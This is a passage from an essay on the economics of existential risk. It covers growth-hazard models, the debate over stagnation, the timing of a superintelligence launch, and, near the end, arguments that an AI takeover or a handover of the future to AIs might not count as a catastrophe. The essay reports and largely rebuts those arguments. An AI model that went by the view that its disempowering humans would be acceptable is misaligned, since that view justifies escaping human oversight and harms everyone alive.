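Here δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A, and Ȧ is how fast technology is improving at that level, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time civilization spends at every level, and therefore halves the cumulative risk.

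Suppose that civilization has to get through 50 years at an annual hazard of 0.1% and then 40 years at 0.5% before it reaches a safe level. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.25, so the chance of survival is 78%. If growth is twice as fast, the stages last 25 and 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.125, and the chance of survival is 88%.

People living through the faster version might well think it was a mistake. The hazard would jump to 0.5% after 25 years instead of 50, and from then until year 65 the faster civilization would be more likely to have perished than the slower one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in slides from January 2025 that people who care mainly about the near future can have good reason to slow technology down.

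Faster growth helps here only because it also brings the safe level sooner. If the dangerous stage began after 25 years but the safe level still took 90 years to reach, the chance of survival would fall to 70%. A burst of AI progress would have this effect if it made biological weapons easier to build without bringing the best defenses any closer.

There may also be no safe level of development. Catastrophe would then be certain at any speed, so faster growth could bring it forward but not make it more likely. A civilization that stopped at a fairly safe level might last far longer than one that hurried on to a dangerous level.

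Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, even if a safe level lies just ahead, because it keeps the hazard constant. But a ten-year pause at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.01 to cumulative risk, which lowers the chance of survival by about 1%.

Growth can also be too slow even if it never stops. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount every year, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is still certain. If technology improves by 2% a year, the hazard adds up to only 0.05 over all time, which leaves a 95% chance of never having a catastrophe.

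### Richer societies buy more safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, an idealized government that can give up consumption in return for safety. It might ban a risky production process, for example, or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. If x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, they consume A × x, and the hazard rate is

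δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale, α is how strongly new technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly sacrifices lower it. In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people sacrifice nothing, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption unchanged and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, because otherwise people could lower the hazard only by becoming poorer and poorer.

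A poor society needs the extra consumption and has less to lose, so the planner accepts new technology and its dangers. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and survival becomes more valuable to them, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself and the planner cares little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air.

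Whether civilization can last forever depends on how quickly the value of further consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less welfare than the one before, and the planner cuts the hazard fast enough to give civilization some chance of lasting forever. If γ is 1 or less, the planner cuts it too slowly and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

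In their illustration, technology grows by 2% a year starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%.

Now suppose technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years. Civilization skips the next decade of the hazard curve, which would have added about 0.011 to cumulative risk. This multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by 0.7 percentage points.

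The gain is small enough that a slightly riskier AI launch would cancel it. If the leap came from launching superintelligence early, and rushing raised the launch risk from 10% to 11%, civilization would be no more likely to survive than without the leap.

A lasting acceleration helps much more. Doubling the growth rate forever would at least halve the cumulative risk, raising the chance of survival from 65% to at least 81%. This is because most of the danger in the illustration lies far in the future. After the peak, the hazard eventually declines by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The prospect of faster growth also makes people safer immediately, because a more valuable future justifies stricter safety policy.

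If growth slowed too much, people would not get rich in time to buy safety. With the same values, catastrophe would be certain if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time.

The illustration is unrealistic in that the planner sacrifices nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, whereas people already make some sacrifices. As of 2020, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this far too low as a measure of those sacrifices, because it leaves out work aimed mainly at smaller disasters and the consumption that regulations prevent. They show that small changes to the formula would let the planner start making sacrifices earlier without affecting the long-run result.

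### Risk from the speed of development

A new technology may be most dangerous when people first develop it. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so if policy stays the same, it multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). Acceleration therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

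The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of a stage of development that would otherwise have a cumulative risk of 0.2, or an 18% chance of catastrophe.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 13% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 18% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 25% |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 33% |

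If ζ is 0, all the danger is state risk. Misuse of AI models people already have is close to this case, since the danger lasts until there are better defenses. A value between 0 and 1 would make sense if developing several systems at once were safer than developing them one after another, perhaps because a single period of heightened security could cover them all.

If ζ is 1, every new system carries its own risk, however soon the next one follows. The economist Chad Jones models risky technology this way, as a game of Russian roulette in which pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the danger of each pull. For AI, this means that the launch carries the same risk whenever it happens, and the only way to avoid that risk is never to launch.

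A value of ζ above 1 means that haste makes each step more dangerous. AI developers might release a system before they have understood its predecessor, or skip tests to keep up with a rival. In the earlier example of capability research doubling in speed, ζ was about 1.3 if safety research kept its old pace and 1 if it doubled in speed too.

ζ for AI, which nobody has measured, therefore depends largely on whether safety research speeds up as much as everything else. ζ is probably above 1 if the hardest parts of alignment research fall behind.

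Good policy can make acceleration safer. Once the planner begins making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Before the sacrifices begin, the limit is still 1.

The higher limit depends on safety measures that cover many dangers at once. When two risky experiments take place together, one sacrifice can protect people from both, whereas experiments that take place one after the other require a sacrifice each time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against any number of biological experiments. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own. Much of AI safety resembles the equipment, since evaluators inspecting one company can't inspect another at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates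 the benefit of shared measures.

If all of the danger came from developing new technology, stopping forever would be safest, since civilization would never take the dangerous steps. State risk changes this because faster growth lowers it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version about a hazard that rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk, so the safest speed can lie between stopping and growing as fast as possible. That speed is always above zero if there is any state risk.

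Even if the best speed is above zero, it may be much slower than today's. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at the current speed, the state risks ahead add up to S and the transition risks to T. If civilization moves at g times the current speed, the cumulative risk is S/g + T × g, which is lowest when g is the square root of S/T. If T is 0.2, the best speed is 41% faster than today's when S is 0.4, 29% slower when S is 0.1, and 78% slower when S is 0.01. People who think that AI is much more dangerous than everything else combined can therefore accept the model and still want much slower progress.

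### Whether the danger will pass

All the benefits of acceleration depend on the future being safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilizations acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that those with enough luck and prudence survive this "time of perils". The time of perils hypothesis is that catastrophic risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is probably false. People who think the present is very dangerous usually blame powerful new technologies. Later technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the danger will keep growing.

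The perilous period would also have to be short. Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has a good chance of a long life afterward, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. Similarly, a civilization facing a 20% risk each century would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

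Thorstad considers several reasons to expect the danger to fall and finds none of them strong enough. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by as much as required. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but much less from a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad considers the argument from wealth one of the best. He examines the version in Aschenbrenner (2020), an earlier draft of the paper on growth.

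In that draft, one part of the economy produces consumer goods and another produces safety. The hazard rises as the economy produces more consumer goods and falls as it produces more safety. As people get richer, they move workers and scientists into safety. Aschenbrenner found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival, and that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting harm.

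Thorstad objects to treating consumption as the cause of risk. Burning more fuel does change the climate, but most of the danger that worries pessimists comes from AI and biotechnology, which become more dangerous as knowledge advances. Moving people into safety work does not always help either. Deflecting a large asteroid would require new technology, which someone could also use to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

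Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model withstands this criticism. In it, technology raises the hazard directly and the Kuznets curve still appears, which answers the objection about consumption. The asteroid example is harder to answer, because the new model assumes that sacrifices can always reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it. If some dangers have no remedy, or if the remedies are dangerous too, β could be smaller than α, and civilization could survive only by giving up more and more of its consumption.

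Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments do not choose the best policy. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Politicians also focus on the next election, and voters may be no more patient. Part of this objection is answered by the fact that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner doesn't have to value the distant future, but it does have to count the benefits to everyone alive.

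If the model's world consists of 20 equal countries, and each counts only the benefits to its own citizens, each ignores 95% of the value of its safety spending. With the values in the illustration, sacrifices then begin more than a century later than they would under a planner who counted everyone. From then on, the hazard is more than ten times as high as it would be under that planner. The chance of survival falls from 65% to less than 5%. A ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, so getting countries to cooperate on safety matters far more than arriving a decade early.

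Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a successful superintelligence could end the danger. Binder's rule for timing a launch relies on this possibility rather than on wealth. Doubts about the Kuznets curve therefore don't count against the rule, though they mean civilization has less hope of becoming safe without superintelligence.

### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove their result for a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which it does not. Technology raises the hazard, while a separate set of policies and protective tools lowers it. These protections improve with the passage of time, and faster technological progress does not speed them up. The hazard at time t is proportional to

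A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2).

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the protections outpace it, so the cumulative risk is 0.02 and the chance of survival is 98%. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

Much of the work that would make AI safer may take time in this way. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, and some safety experiments have to run for months to show whether a problem comes back. If AI development speeds up but this work does not, the counterexample is a better guide than the main result.

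Some commentators have nevertheless read the paper as a case for speed. 2PM takes it to show that a pause usually makes catastrophe more likely, and *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post whose full title calls acceleration the solution to AI risk, also draws on it. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the argument for faster AI development more carefully. It holds for someone who believes three things:

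1. AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
2. The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
3. Policymakers will strike close to the best balance between consumption and safety.

All three conditions are doubtful. On the first, AI may speed up work done on computers long before it speeds up factories, clinical trials or diplomacy. The second fails if more research makes launching superintelligence safer, unless that research speeds up as well. On the third, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by conventional economic standards.

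According to the slides, the argument also has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI once developers have built it. In the model, stricter regulation is one of the main benefits of getting richer. The slides add that the argument does not count against slowing particular kinds of AI development. A halt to all technological progress would prolong exposure to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens and delay the defenses, but a limit on training the largest AI models would let most other research continue, although it would delay any defense that needed those models.

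McAleese prefers to slow dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones, a strategy Bostrom calls differential technological development. The balanced model cannot represent this strategy because all technologies in it advance at the same speed.

Suppose a technique for making dangerous viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defense in 20. In the years between, the hazard is 0.5%.

| Change | Virus technique arrives | Defense arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
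|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 10 | year 20 | 4.9% |
| Both twice as fast | year 5 | year 10 | 2.5% |
| Both half as fast | year 20 | year 40 | 9.5% |
| Only the technique twice as fast | year 5 | year 20 | 7.2% |
| Only the defense twice as fast | year 10 | year 10 | 0% |

As Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, speeding up both technologies is safer than slowing both. But speeding up only the defense is safer still, and speeding up only the technique is worse than doing nothing. They accept this, writing that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

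*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that if transformative AI comes soon, several years of differential development could be quite valuable. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Trammell is now studying how the speed and order in which new technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe.

For AI, the aim would be to have better alignment methods, secure software and fast vaccine production before anyone launches superintelligence. Governments could pay for defenses that companies have little reason to build. But the same technology often helps both attackers and defenders. Its developer may then have to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

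## Stagnation as a reason to hurry

Anyone who thinks that technology is slowing down may see advanced AI as the only way out of the dangerous period. The argument for hurrying goes like this:

1. Without advanced AI, innovation will slow down a great deal or stop.
2. A slower world will stay longer at a dangerous level of technology, or lose the ability to build AI safely.
3. Advanced AI should therefore come sooner.

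MacAskill takes stagnation seriously in *What We Owe the Future*, but he doesn't draw this conclusion. He writes that speeding up AI could make stagnation less likely, but that he doesn't know whether doing so would be good or bad overall (quoted in Eli Lifland, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, 2022).

### Whether research is getting harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, the effective number of American researchers rose 23-fold, yet growth in overall economic efficiency fell by almost half. Each researcher's contribution to growth therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers has to double every 14 years to keep growth constant.

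The same thing happened within particular fields. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, for the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms in the study.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. If efficiency starts at 100 and researchers add one unit a year, growth is 1%. When efficiency reaches 200, the same addition is growth of only 0.5%, so the researchers appear half as productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Survival may depend more on a few particular inventions, such as fast vaccines and secure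 software, than on efficiency growth by either measure.

Lifland agrees that research has become harder but suspects the statistics exaggerate the decline in research productivity. By MacAskill's estimate, research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while growth rates have stayed level or fallen slightly. Lifland thinks true growth rates may have risen between 5-fold and 50-fold, partly because economic statistics barely count the benefits of the internet. Research productivity would then have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 instead of 500. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute that there has been any decline, and that their explanations have critics too.

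### Whether discoveries are less disruptive

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace earlier work. To score a paper, they took all later papers that cite it or its references, then subtracted the share that cite both from the share that cite only the paper. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper and none cite its references.

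Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 for disruptiveness if anyone cites it. Such entries became rarer as databases improved. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline vanished for papers and shrank for patents. Of 100 removed papers they checked, 93 did have references that the database had missed.

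In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that their critics' database contained many entries that were not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they excluded every entry without references, they still found that disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness. Some of the studies compared things like car models or recorded music instead of using citations. AI research was an exception, becoming more disruptive after 2014. In one study of 41 million papers, the share of disruptive papers fell from almost 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. That is a much milder kind of stagnation, in which breakthroughs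 keep coming but take more papers to produce.

It is also doubtful that the index measures breakthroughs. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) shows that the index ranks Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries in science, far ahead of China. The paper suggests that the index may reflect citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems. The figures on research productivity support the first premise better.

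### Fewer people to do research

Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen so fast, and that rise will be harder to sustain if the population shrinks. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that the world's birth rate has probably fallen below the level needed to replace the population for the first time in history. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Low- and middle-income countries account for most of the recent decline in fertility, according to Fernández-Villaverde (2026) in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*.

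Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what a shrinking population would do to growth. In his model, the growth rate of knowledge is

αN^λ × A^(−β),

where N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge and α sets the scale. The exponent λ (here not the background hazard) measures how much extra people help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If N keeps falling, growth fades to zero and living standards level off while the population slowly disappears. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With the population falling by 1% a year and growth starting at 1%, income per person would end up 60% to 90% above today's level.

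This would take a long time. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, Jones's formula gives 85 to 133 years for knowledge to get halfway to its final level. The table uses the same rate of decline, with λ at 1 and β at 3, and assumes that the population starts shrinking immediately.

| Years from now | Growth with a constant population | Growth with a shrinking population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
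| 5 | 0.87% | 0.85% |
| 50 | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| 200 | 0.14% | 0.08% |

After five years, knowledge would be less than half a percent behind where steady 1% growth would have taken it, and after fifty years, about 20% behind. Even then, most of the shortfall would come from ideas getting harder to find, since knowledge would be about 18% behind even with a constant population.

The world's population is still growing, so a five-year halt to AI development would end long before the population peaks, and even a thirty-year halt would end around the earlier of the two projected dates for the peak. The populations of some countries with many researchers, including Japan and China, are already shrinking, but a larger share of people could go into research, as has happened in the past. Population decline is therefore a reason to worry about a halt lasting generations, but it gives little reason to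 worry about a short one.

The decline might also reverse. Groups that have many children could eventually make up most of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has exceeded seven births per woman. MacAskill doubts that such groups will reverse the decline, because modern secular culture has already led some religious groups to have smaller families.

### What current AI can do about it

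If developers stopped building more powerful AI, scientists could keep using existing models. Suppose those models doubled the effective number of researchers and never improved again. With a constant population and the same assumptions as in the table, growth would jump to 2% and take about 17 years to fall back to 1%. A tenfold increase would keep growth above 1% for about 30 years. Existing AI could therefore delay stagnation for decades.

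It is too early to say how large the increase will be. Experiments have found clear gains in writing and coding, especially for less skilled workers, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* points out that different measures of research productivity do not rise and fall together. It also cites evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics. If so, using a second model to check the first would catch fewer errors than scientists might expect.

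AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, shows that AI can open up neglected areas of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein that found basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown before AlphaFold2's release. The same paper discusses models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. In these models, more capable AI encourages scientists to explore further afield, which can spread knowledge more thinly and slow growth.

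*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that once AI can do research as well as people, adding computing power will add researchers, which could far outweigh the tendency of research to get harder. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this has begun in AI research. The estimate is weaker evidence about medicine or energy, where experiments take longer. If the effect spreads to such fields, innovation may speed up well before superintelligence arrives. The first premise would then be true only of a world that gave up today's AI as well as superintelligence.

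### How long stagnation might last

MacAskill gave a 35% chance that economic growth would slow this century without a global catastrophe. Lifland and four other forecasters put it at 5%. Much of the disagreement was about AI. Lifland thought transformative AI was about 80% likely by 2100, while MacAskill's figures implied about 33%.

Deciding whether to halt AI depends on the chance of stagnation if transformative AI does not arrive. Lifland calculates that MacAskill's figures imply a chance of about 52%, compared with 25% on Lifland's own. The two are much closer on this question, and recent progress in AI does little to settle it.

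MacAskill imagines a 90% chance that stagnation would last a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it would last ten thousand years. The average is over a thousand years, but using it overstates the danger, because most of that average comes from the unlikely long case and civilization can end only once. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, two centuries carry an 18% risk of catastrophe and ten thousand years make it almost certain. The overall risk is therefore about 26%, compared with 69% if stagnation were certain to last the average length. With the tournament superforecasters' much lower hazard of 0.001% a year, the overall risk is only about 1%.

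Stagnation ends if even one country restarts sustained progress. If 20 independent societies each have a 1% chance per century of doing so, the chance that all of them fail for a thousand years is 13%. If the whole world shares one culture with the same 1% chance, the chance of failure over that period is 90%. MacAskill worries that the world is moving towards a single culture, which might turn against science, and that a world government could make this worse. Population decline would also leave fewer unusual societies that might restart progress.

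Lifland gives less than a 5% chance that the world would become uniform and stay so for millennia, especially without technology to enforce uniformity. Lifland also expects that some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation looked likely, because success could make them world powers. The video-makers A Happier World, summarizing MacAskill's chapter, cite the slowdowns in the Islamic world after the eleventh century and in Greece after 300 BC. Both lasted for centuries, but progress later resumed elsewhere. A worldwide stagnation would be harder to escape because no region would be outside it.

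### Whether institutions would get worse

A world with slower growth might also become worse at handling AI. When average income grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and most groups can gain at once. Without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense. Politics might then become more hostile, governments less willing to share information, and officials less able to judge technical evidence. These changes would make it harder to agree on safety standards or inspect a rival's data centers.

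The argument is plausible but speculative, because institutions can decline in fast-growing countries and improve in stagnant ones. Rapid AI progress could also damage trust, for instance by putting many people out of work at once.

Even if institutions decline, that doesn't necessarily favor an early launch. Suppose that safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year but worsening institutions raise it by 2%, so it falls by about 8% a year overall. With a launch risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait grows from 30 years to 35, because it takes longer to make the launch safe. Decline favors launching immediately only if it cancels nearly all the progress from research, which in this example means raising the launch risk by at least 9.6% a year.

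### Living standards, danger and lost opportunity

People who warn about stagnation often conflate three claims: that slow growth is bad for living standards, that it is dangerous, and that the opportunity to build safe AI might close.

Slow growth would leave many people poorer than they could have been, but not necessarily poorer than they are now. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* explains that income per person can rise even while the population falls, and in Jones's model it levels off well above where it started. The forgone income is a loss to human welfare, but it doesn't show that civilization is less likely to survive.

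The danger of stagnation depends on the yearly hazard and on how long the stagnation lasts. In a magazine essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum post, replied that stagnation might be safer if risk is low today and AI would raise it to a very high peak. Permanent stagnation is fatal in the long run, but at a hazard of 0.1% a year, it would take more than two centuries to match the danger of a single AI launch with a 20% risk. Stagnation would also delay the invention of new weapons.

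Delaying advanced AI is different from never building it. On MacAskill's figures, a world that never built it would have a 52% chance of stagnation, which would carry a 26% risk of catastrophe at an annual hazard of 0.1%, for a total risk of about 14%. Building AI ten years later adds ten years of background hazard, or about 1%, and the resulting slowdown in research is too small to change this much. The risk of stagnation without advanced AI is therefore a reason to build it sooner only if a delay could become permanent.

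The EA Forum essay *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed* argues that never building advanced AI would be almost as great a loss as extinction. Humanity might survive for a long time, but it would stay exposed to natural disasters and would probably never settle other stars or achieve great abundance. The essay counts this as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential.

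This is an argument against never building AI, and it assumes that nothing else could end these risks. Natural disasters give it little support. Even at the highest extinction rate compatible with the survival of the genus *Homo*, one in 870,000 years, waiting ten thousand years would carry only about a 1% risk. Man-made dangers leave much less time to wait.

The opportunity could close in several ways. A world authority might ban superintelligence and suppress all research on it, or a war or plague might cause a collapse from which civilization never fully recovered. A shrinking population could lose the ability to restart growth. In a version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, a society can return to lasting growth if it adopts the best policies soon enough, but after too long a delay even an ideal planner would no longer choose to escape the decline.

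Binder's rule can include this by adding the yearly chance of the opportunity closing for good to the background hazard. This pessimistically treats a lost opportunity as a complete failure. With a background hazard of 0.1%, a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, a 0.1% yearly chance of closing would shorten the best wait from 30 years to 23, and a 1% chance would shorten it to seven.

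For the next few decades, it is hard to defend a chance as high as 1% a year of losing the ability to build superintelligence. Researchers have published many of the methods for building AI, copies of open-weight models exist all over the world, and better algorithms keep making powerful systems cheaper. For now, it seems more likely that a careless developer will build superintelligence too early than that everyone will lose the ability to build it.

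A permanent ban is the main exception, because it could prevent advanced AI from being built even while the knowledge and hardware still existed. A later Congress could repeal an ordinary law such as the one Sanders proposed, and other countries might not follow it. A worldwide ban with strict enforcement would be much harder to undo. Governments could reduce the risk of a permanent halt by making any halt expire unless they voted to renew it, which would keep the option of building advanced AI without bringing the launch forward.

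## What the decision is meant to protect

Two people can agree on every probability and still want to launch superintelligence at different times. Suppose both think that the launch risk is 20% today, that safety research cuts it by 10% a year, and that the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The first wants civilization to last and would wait 30 years. The second wants to be alive after a successful launch, and has a 2.5% chance of dying each year from all causes. The rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives the second person a break-even risk of 20%, which equals today's launch risk, so they would launch today.

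Bostrom contrasts the person-affecting view, which counts people who exist now, with an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it harms people alive today, not because it prevents future generations from existing.

Some person-affecting views also count people who will be born later, but this makes little difference in practice. A decision as large as when to launch superintelligence would affect who has children and when, so almost none of the people born later would have existed under a different launch date. The choice of date therefore doesn't make their lives better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

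### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

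Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could use their stars for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the value. Raising the chance of never starting by one percentage point would lose just as much on average. He therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

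This is why the earlier calculations could ignore lost time. On the impersonal view, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. This has the same effect on the best launch date as adding a billionth to λ. Even the superforecasters' background hazard of 0.001% a year is ten thousand times larger than that.

The argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* favors whichever launch date gives civilization the best chance of surviving and spreading, which need not be late. A reference entry with the same title notes that later writers often use the phrase for the value that extinction would destroy, although Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

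Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a good life matters equally regardless of when it is lived or how many other people exist. He thinks the conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were somewhat weaker, but discounting the future can change it a great deal. If well-being counts for 1% less with each year until it occurs, a year's delay reduces the value of everything after the launch by 1%. A one-percentage-point cut in risk is then worth waiting about one year for, not ten million. For the person who would have waited 30 years, the best wait falls to seven.

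Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but without it, possible future people can outweigh everyone alive. If 10²³ people might live at once, cutting existential risk by one in a billion is worth a hundred trillion lives, over ten thousand times the present population. Some critics reject any view that gives living people so little weight. It is also doubtful that anyone could tell whether an action lowers the risk by one in a billion or raises it.

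Bostrom reached a different conclusion for person-affecting utilitarians. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. He considered this an enormous disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against aging in our lifetimes below about 1%. Such a breakthrough could give vastly longer lives to people who were still alive when it came. People alive now would therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age before then against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses this tradeoff to calculate launch dates for advanced AI.

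### Whether AI successors would count

Bostrom treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of nearly everything. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and opposes pausing it, objects that an AI takeover might not fit. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind, but AIs that killed or disempowered humans could still build one and spread through space, and their lives might be as valuable as ours. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no reason to prefer humans just because they are human.

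Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could have other reasons for delay. For example, the AIs might not be conscious, or their goals might lead to immense suffering. But he complains that people who favor delay rarely defend such premises, so he suspects that they really want to preserve the human species for its own sake. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024), he considered three moral perspectives and found that only one, which was not total utilitarianism, clearly favored a long delay.

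The weight formula for recoverable disasters shows how valuable an AI civilization would have to be to change the launch date. If it were worth half as much as a human-controlled one, a takeover would have a weight of 50%, so a 20% launch risk would count as 10%, and the best wait would fall from 30 years to 23. If it were worth 90% as much, the best wait would be seven years. Delay would stop helping only if the AI civilization were worth about 95% as much. A utilitarian with even a modest reason to expect less value from AI successors would therefore favor waiting when the background hazard is low.

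A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that most of the value in the future would probably come from beings that someone had created deliberately, not from AIs that happened to be useful for economic work. Some humans already want to fill the universe with good lives, whereas nobody knows what an unaligned AI would want. Barnett replies that developers will train AIs on human data, so their values may not be so alien. He also compares a takeover with ordinary generational change, in which everyone alive dies and people with different values replace them. But children inherit much of their parents' biology and culture, which makes them safer successors than an AI whose training has failed.

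Uncertainty about AI's moral value also affects the decision. Someone might think an AI civilization is equally likely to be worthless or twice as valuable as a human one. Their expected loss from a takeover would be zero, but they would still have reason to find out which is true first, because a takeover would probably be irreversible. Barnett answers that uncertainty alone favors neither side, and that people whom AI could have saved would die during the wait.

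Forethought has published a related argument for handing the future to AIs that pursue what is good. The handover would only need to lead to a better future than humans would otherwise create, not a perfect one. This is a reason to consider a deliberate handover to AIs with the right goals, but it has little bearing on the AIs that a failed launch would leave in charge.

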